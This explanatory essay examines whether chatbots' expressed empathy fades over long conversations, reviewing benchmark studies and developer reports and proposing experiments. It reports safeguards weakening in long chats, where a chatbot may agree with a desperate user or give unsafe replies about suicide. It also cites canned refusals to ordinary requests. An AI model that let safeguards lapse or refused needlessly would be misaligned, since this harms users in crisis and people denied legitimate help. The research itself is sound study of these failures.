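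Inzlicht and colleagues set aside whether a chatbot can feel anything and studied only the empathy it expresses. All the evidence below has the same limit. It can show whether a chatbot's sympathetic wording becomes rarer or stays steady, but not whether the chatbot feels less, or feels anything at all.

### Why a chatbot does not wear out

A chatbot produces its replies with a language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its replies. Developers normally keep these weights fixed while people use the model. Each reply depends on the weights, some randomness, and the text the model is given, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

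A conversation with a grieving widow does not change a language model's weights. The next user gets the same model, even if a million other people have told it their troubles that day. A language model has nothing like the spent elements in Wagner's model of habituation.

A break doesn't help a chatbot either, though it might help a tired nurse. If a user leaves a conversation in which the chatbot has become curt and returns a week later, the model still has the same weights and the same text, so it will probably still be curt.

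A chatbot's behavior can still change as the text of the conversation grows. The developer's instructions make up a smaller share of the text, and the chatbot's earlier replies become examples for its later ones. If the instructions are 500 words long and each exchange adds 300 words, they fall from 45% of the text after two exchanges to 14% after ten. The influence of text on a model doesn't depend only on its length, but the instructions may lose influence as other text is added.

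OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. The notes should make ChatGPT more alert to a user's distress, but a mistaken note could cause ChatGPT to misunderstand the user again. In OpenAI's evaluations, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

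Retraining can also change how a chatbot responds. Developers regularly replace a model with a new version, which may answer the same message very differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares two versions of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them and the October version in 92%. Retraining could also make a model worse, for instance if other rewards came to outweigh care, as they can in simulated agents.

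Developers may also make a new version less warm on purpose. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage real-world relationships when a user seems to be growing too attached to it. A lonely user might find these replies colder than the affectionate ones he used to get, though they may be better for him.

### Fifteen turns with simulated users

*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 simulated people with problems such as stress at work. One program tracked each simulated person's thoughts and feelings, and another wrote the person's messages. Conversations lasted up to 15 turns, each a message and a reply, but the simulated person could leave early. A third program then rated the conversation from that person's point of view, scoring ten qualities from 1 to 5.

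| Model | Empathy | Solving the problem | Avoiding repetition | Average of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.30 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 4.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.45 | 3.42 | 3.96 | 4.12 |
| GPT-5 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 2.98 | 3.19 | 3.50 |
| Doubao-Pro | 2.74 | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.81 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o were about equally good at expressing empathy, but GPT-5 was better at helping with the problem. The rankings are somewhat uncertain because Qwen3-235B, the model with the highest average, also gave the ratings and may have favoured its own style. Its empathy ratings also agreed only moderately with those of people who had talked to some of the models (r = .41).

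Ye and colleagues report turn-by-turn scores for Doubao-Pro, which ranked 15th of the 20. Its score for avoiding repetition fell markedly as conversations went on, and its other scores fell slightly. The true decline may have been steeper. The simulated people who left early mostly did so because the support was poor, so the later averages came from the conversations that were going better.

A chatbot can repeat itself without its response weakening. If it begins every reply by saying how hard this must be, it expresses as much sympathy the tenth time as the first, but the reader may have got used to it. Inzlicht and colleagues also worry that people accustomed to a chatbot's endless sympathy may come to think less of the limited sympathy they get from other people.

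### Instructions that fade

Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, compared two ways of making a small language model more empathetic: giving it detailed written instructions, and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on examples of suitably empathetic replies. They tried both methods on Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for conversations about distressing, social and personal situations.

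| Model | Unchanged | With instructions | With an adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Shayegani and colleagues also compared conversations of 2, 6 and 10 turns. Models with adapters kept to the intended style best as conversations lengthened, while models given instructions lost more of it, especially Phi-3-mini. The researchers think the instructions have less influence as the text grows, and that each cooler reply makes the next one cooler.

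The unchanged models shifted most, and they had no instructions about empathy to dilute, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. The conversations may have changed. Someone who has just received bad news often starts by describing it and then moves on to practical questions, which call for less sympathy.

In one of the paper's examples, a user with cancer asked how a type of immunotherapy works. The researchers had written the chatbot's earlier replies in an empathetic style, so every version of the model started from the same warm conversation. The unchanged model gave technical details and advised consulting a doctor. The model with instructions added some reassurance, while the one with an adapter also praised the user for learning about the options and promised support at every step. The earlier empathetic replies were therefore not enough to keep the unchanged model warm, but a patient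 who wants to understand a drug might well prefer its plainer answer.

The researchers designed the patterns of empathy they wanted, trained the adapters on replies that fitted them, and scored the results with programs that looked for the same patterns. A high score therefore shows that a model had learned the pattern and kept to it, but not that its answers were better for the patient.

### Ratings from the users themselves

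*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports on 695 conversations that 109 employees of a large technology company had with chatbots about their own problems and tasks. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, all now old models. Conversations averaged ten replies, and afterwards the users rated the empathy of each reply from 1 to 5. They considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the replies.

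Suh and colleagues found that conversations with at least one poor reply got much lower overall empathy ratings, by about 0.66 points, after adjusting for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. These conversations were also longer, averaging 11.7 turns compared with 9.5 for those without one.

That difference could arise even if chatbots don't get worse as they go on, because longer conversations have more chances to go wrong. If 3% of replies are poor at every stage, 14% of five-turn conversations and 46% of twenty-turn conversations will contain a poor reply. Plotting the ratings by turn, using only conversations of similar length, would be a better test. Suh and colleagues have collected the ratings needed for this.

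Some of their examples show a chatbot doing better as the conversation gets longer. One user mentioned cutting a dog's walks short and felt heard when the chatbot brought this up later. Another got a detailed plan for a backpacking trip only after four rounds of feedback. One of the worst failures, by contrast, happened without a long conversation. A user who felt guilty about suing a sister got a standard reply that the chatbot could not help and that it was important to talk to someone who could.

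Instructions also seem to have worked better here than in the adapter study. Users rated GPT-4 about 0.35 points higher when its instructions encouraged empathy. This may be because GPT-4 is much more capable than Llama-3-8B or Phi-3-mini. But the rating covers the whole conversation, so the effect could have faded towards the end.

The three studies measured different things, and none of them is a full test of whether a chatbot keeps acting in the user's interests.

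| Study | Expressed empathy | Usefulness | The user's interests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Ratings of problem-solving and mood | Partly, through a safety rating |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Fit with the designers' patterns | Not directly | Not directly |
| Suh and colleagues | Real users' ratings | Users' reports of whether the task succeeded | Not directly |

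### When sympathy stops helping

Later studies suggest that a chatbot can keep sounding sympathetic long after the sympathy stops being useful. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, the most capable of which was GPT-4o, on simulated users in ethically awkward situations. The users began hesitantly, then blamed other people, challenged the chatbot and finally refused to take any responsibility. Failures became more likely as the users grew more heated. Some chatbots repeated the same refusal word for word, while others offered a stock expression of sympathy, then went straight to a moral rule.

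Because the users grew more hostile on a fixed schedule, the study can't separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of an angry user. A nurse might also become curt with a patient who insulted her for an hour, and we wouldn't need habituation to explain it.

Training for empathy can make a chatbot repetitive. One of the five models, Emotional-LLaMA, was Llama-3-8B with extra training in emotional support. Deng and colleagues scored the replies from 1 to 10 and measured how much each chatbot's replies overlapped with one another.

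| Model | Empathy | Ethical guidance | Overlap between replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 | 6.6 | 0.14 |
| Emotional-LLaMA | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.04 |

The extra training raised empathy slightly but more than doubled the overlap. GPT-4o scored highest for empathy and repeated itself least, so greater empathy doesn't require more repetition.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, propose a way of scoring whether a reply gives a person what she needs. They represent her unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, which roughly correspond to being understood, being comforted and being able to act. At zero she has no unmet needs. Each reply moves her some distance in some direction, and its score is

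ΔE = |v| cos θ

where |v| is the strength of the reply and θ is the angle between its direction and the direct route to zero. A forceful reply with a strength of 5 scores nothing if it is at right angles to what she needs, while a modest reply with a strength of 2 scores the full 2 points if it is exactly on target. A reply that makes things worse gets a negative score.

To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell by 4.4 points on average. A simpler score that left out direction rose by about 1.7, so it rated the empty replies higher than the originals.

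Direction matters more in a long conversation because the person's needs change. On the first evening after losing her job, a woman may mostly want comfort. By the fifteenth turn, she may need to work out how to pay the rent. If the chatbot is still comforting her, its response is as strong as before but no longer fits what she needs. An evaluator who counted only sympathetic phrases would miss this problem.

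### Safeguards in long conversations

The most serious failures put users in danger. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

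OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows. More accurately, the training remains in the weights but has less influence on later replies. This differs from fading empathy because the dangerous reply could be the warmest in the conversation. A chatbot that goes along with everything a desperate person says may sound very sympathetic.

Developers have since reported improvements. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in tests on difficult long conversations that it chose because they were likely to cause failures. The company set the standard and did the measuring, and clinicians do not all share that standard. When mental health experts rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

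In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a further update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

These tests included conversations in which the danger becomes clear gradually. A question about medicine doses may look harmless by itself but alarming after an hour of hopeless messages. In such cases, a longer conversation should make a chatbot more careful because it provides more evidence of need. Exposure can therefore strengthen a chatbot's response, as it does in rats that live with pups, though for a different reason.

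Anthropic tested its own Claude models in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of the scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. These percentages don't show whether any of the models got worse between the first turn and the last.

In outside testing, Common Sense Media (2026) examined Claude using accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources and persisted even if they pushed back or tried to change the subject. This is good evidence of persistence within a conversation, though a few rounds of pushback are a less demanding test than a conversation that lasts all night.

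### How to test for habituation

Habituation should wear off after a break, but a chatbot's recovery in a new conversation is very weak evidence of habituation. If the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations, it starts with only its original instructions, so its response should recover no matter what weakened it. A failure to recover would be more informative, because it would suggest that notes or memories had carried something over.

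Long neutral conversations make a better comparison. Researchers could end every conversation with the same message, in which a user says her father has just died, and vary what comes before it. If 30 turns about spreadsheets weakened the reply as much as 30 turns about other sad events, exposure to distress would not be the cause.

In *HEART* (2026), sixteen models and a group of people each wrote the next reply in the same 300 emotional conversations, and human raters compared the replies without knowing who wrote them. In comparisons between a model and a person, raters preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%. The conversations were fixed in advance, so the results do not show whether the people or the models would have shown fatigue. To test this, researchers could keep the format and vary the length and subject of the earlier conversation.

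The explanations predict different results:

| Before the news of the death | If distress causes habituation | If long text dilutes instructions | If the model copies its earlier replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Full response | Full response | Full response |
| 30 turns about distressing events | Weak | Weak | Depends on how warm the earlier replies were |
| 30 turns about spreadsheets | Full | Weak | Matter-of-fact |
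| 30 distressing turns, then 5 about spreadsheets | Partly recovers | Still weak | More matter-of-fact |

The last row tests whether a new stimulus restores the response, as a mouse can make a cat turn its head at the bell again. To isolate the effect of a chatbot copying its earlier replies, researchers could write those replies themselves, warm in one version and curt in another. They would need about 64 conversations in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. That many conversations would be easy to run with a chatbot, though it would be hard to recruit as many bereaved people.

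One group of raters should see only the final message and reply, and another should see the whole conversation. If only the second group finds the reply disappointing, the problem is probably repetition, but if both groups do, the reply itself has become weaker. Both groups should rate sympathy, usefulness and safety separately, because one could decline without the others.

Existing data might give a first indication. Shayegani and colleagues averaged their results on conversation length across four kinds of task, from personal crises to help with writing. If the loss was about as large in the writing conversations, something other than distress must have caused much of it.

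Even if distress turned out to matter, the chatbot would not have habituated in quite the way a person does. Deleting the conversation would restore its response, but a week's rest would not. The loss would count as drift only if it lasted beyond that conversation, which might happen if the developer trained the next version on such conversations and it learned to imitate the weaker replies.

### One victim or many

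Compassion fade needs a separate test because it concerns the number of victims, not the length of the conversation. *BAIT* (2026), a related benchmark, tests whether language models can find passages in news stories that are likely to bias a reader, including passages that exploit the identifiable victim effect. One of its examples describes a seven-year-old called Emma who loved football and drawing and died of a preventable disease. A model that recognizes this technique might still be swayed by it, as might a psychologist who studies the effect.

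Researchers could show a model an appeal for one sick child or for eight and ask how much of a fixed budget it would spend. Each appeal should appear in a new conversation, since people give more to larger groups when they see the appeals side by side. The researchers should also invent new names and circumstances, because a model that recognized a famous experiment might give the answer it had learned was rational, then behave differently when a real charity asked it to divide up the charity's funds.

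Testing the effect of repeated exposure to victims would require another version of the experiment. A model could consider 50 similar appeals for sick children in one conversation, in random order so that the later ones were no less serious on average. If it offered less to the later children, the researchers could repeat the experiment with 49 requests for office equipment followed by one sick child. They would also have to give the model a new budget for each request, or it might offer less because it had already spent the money.
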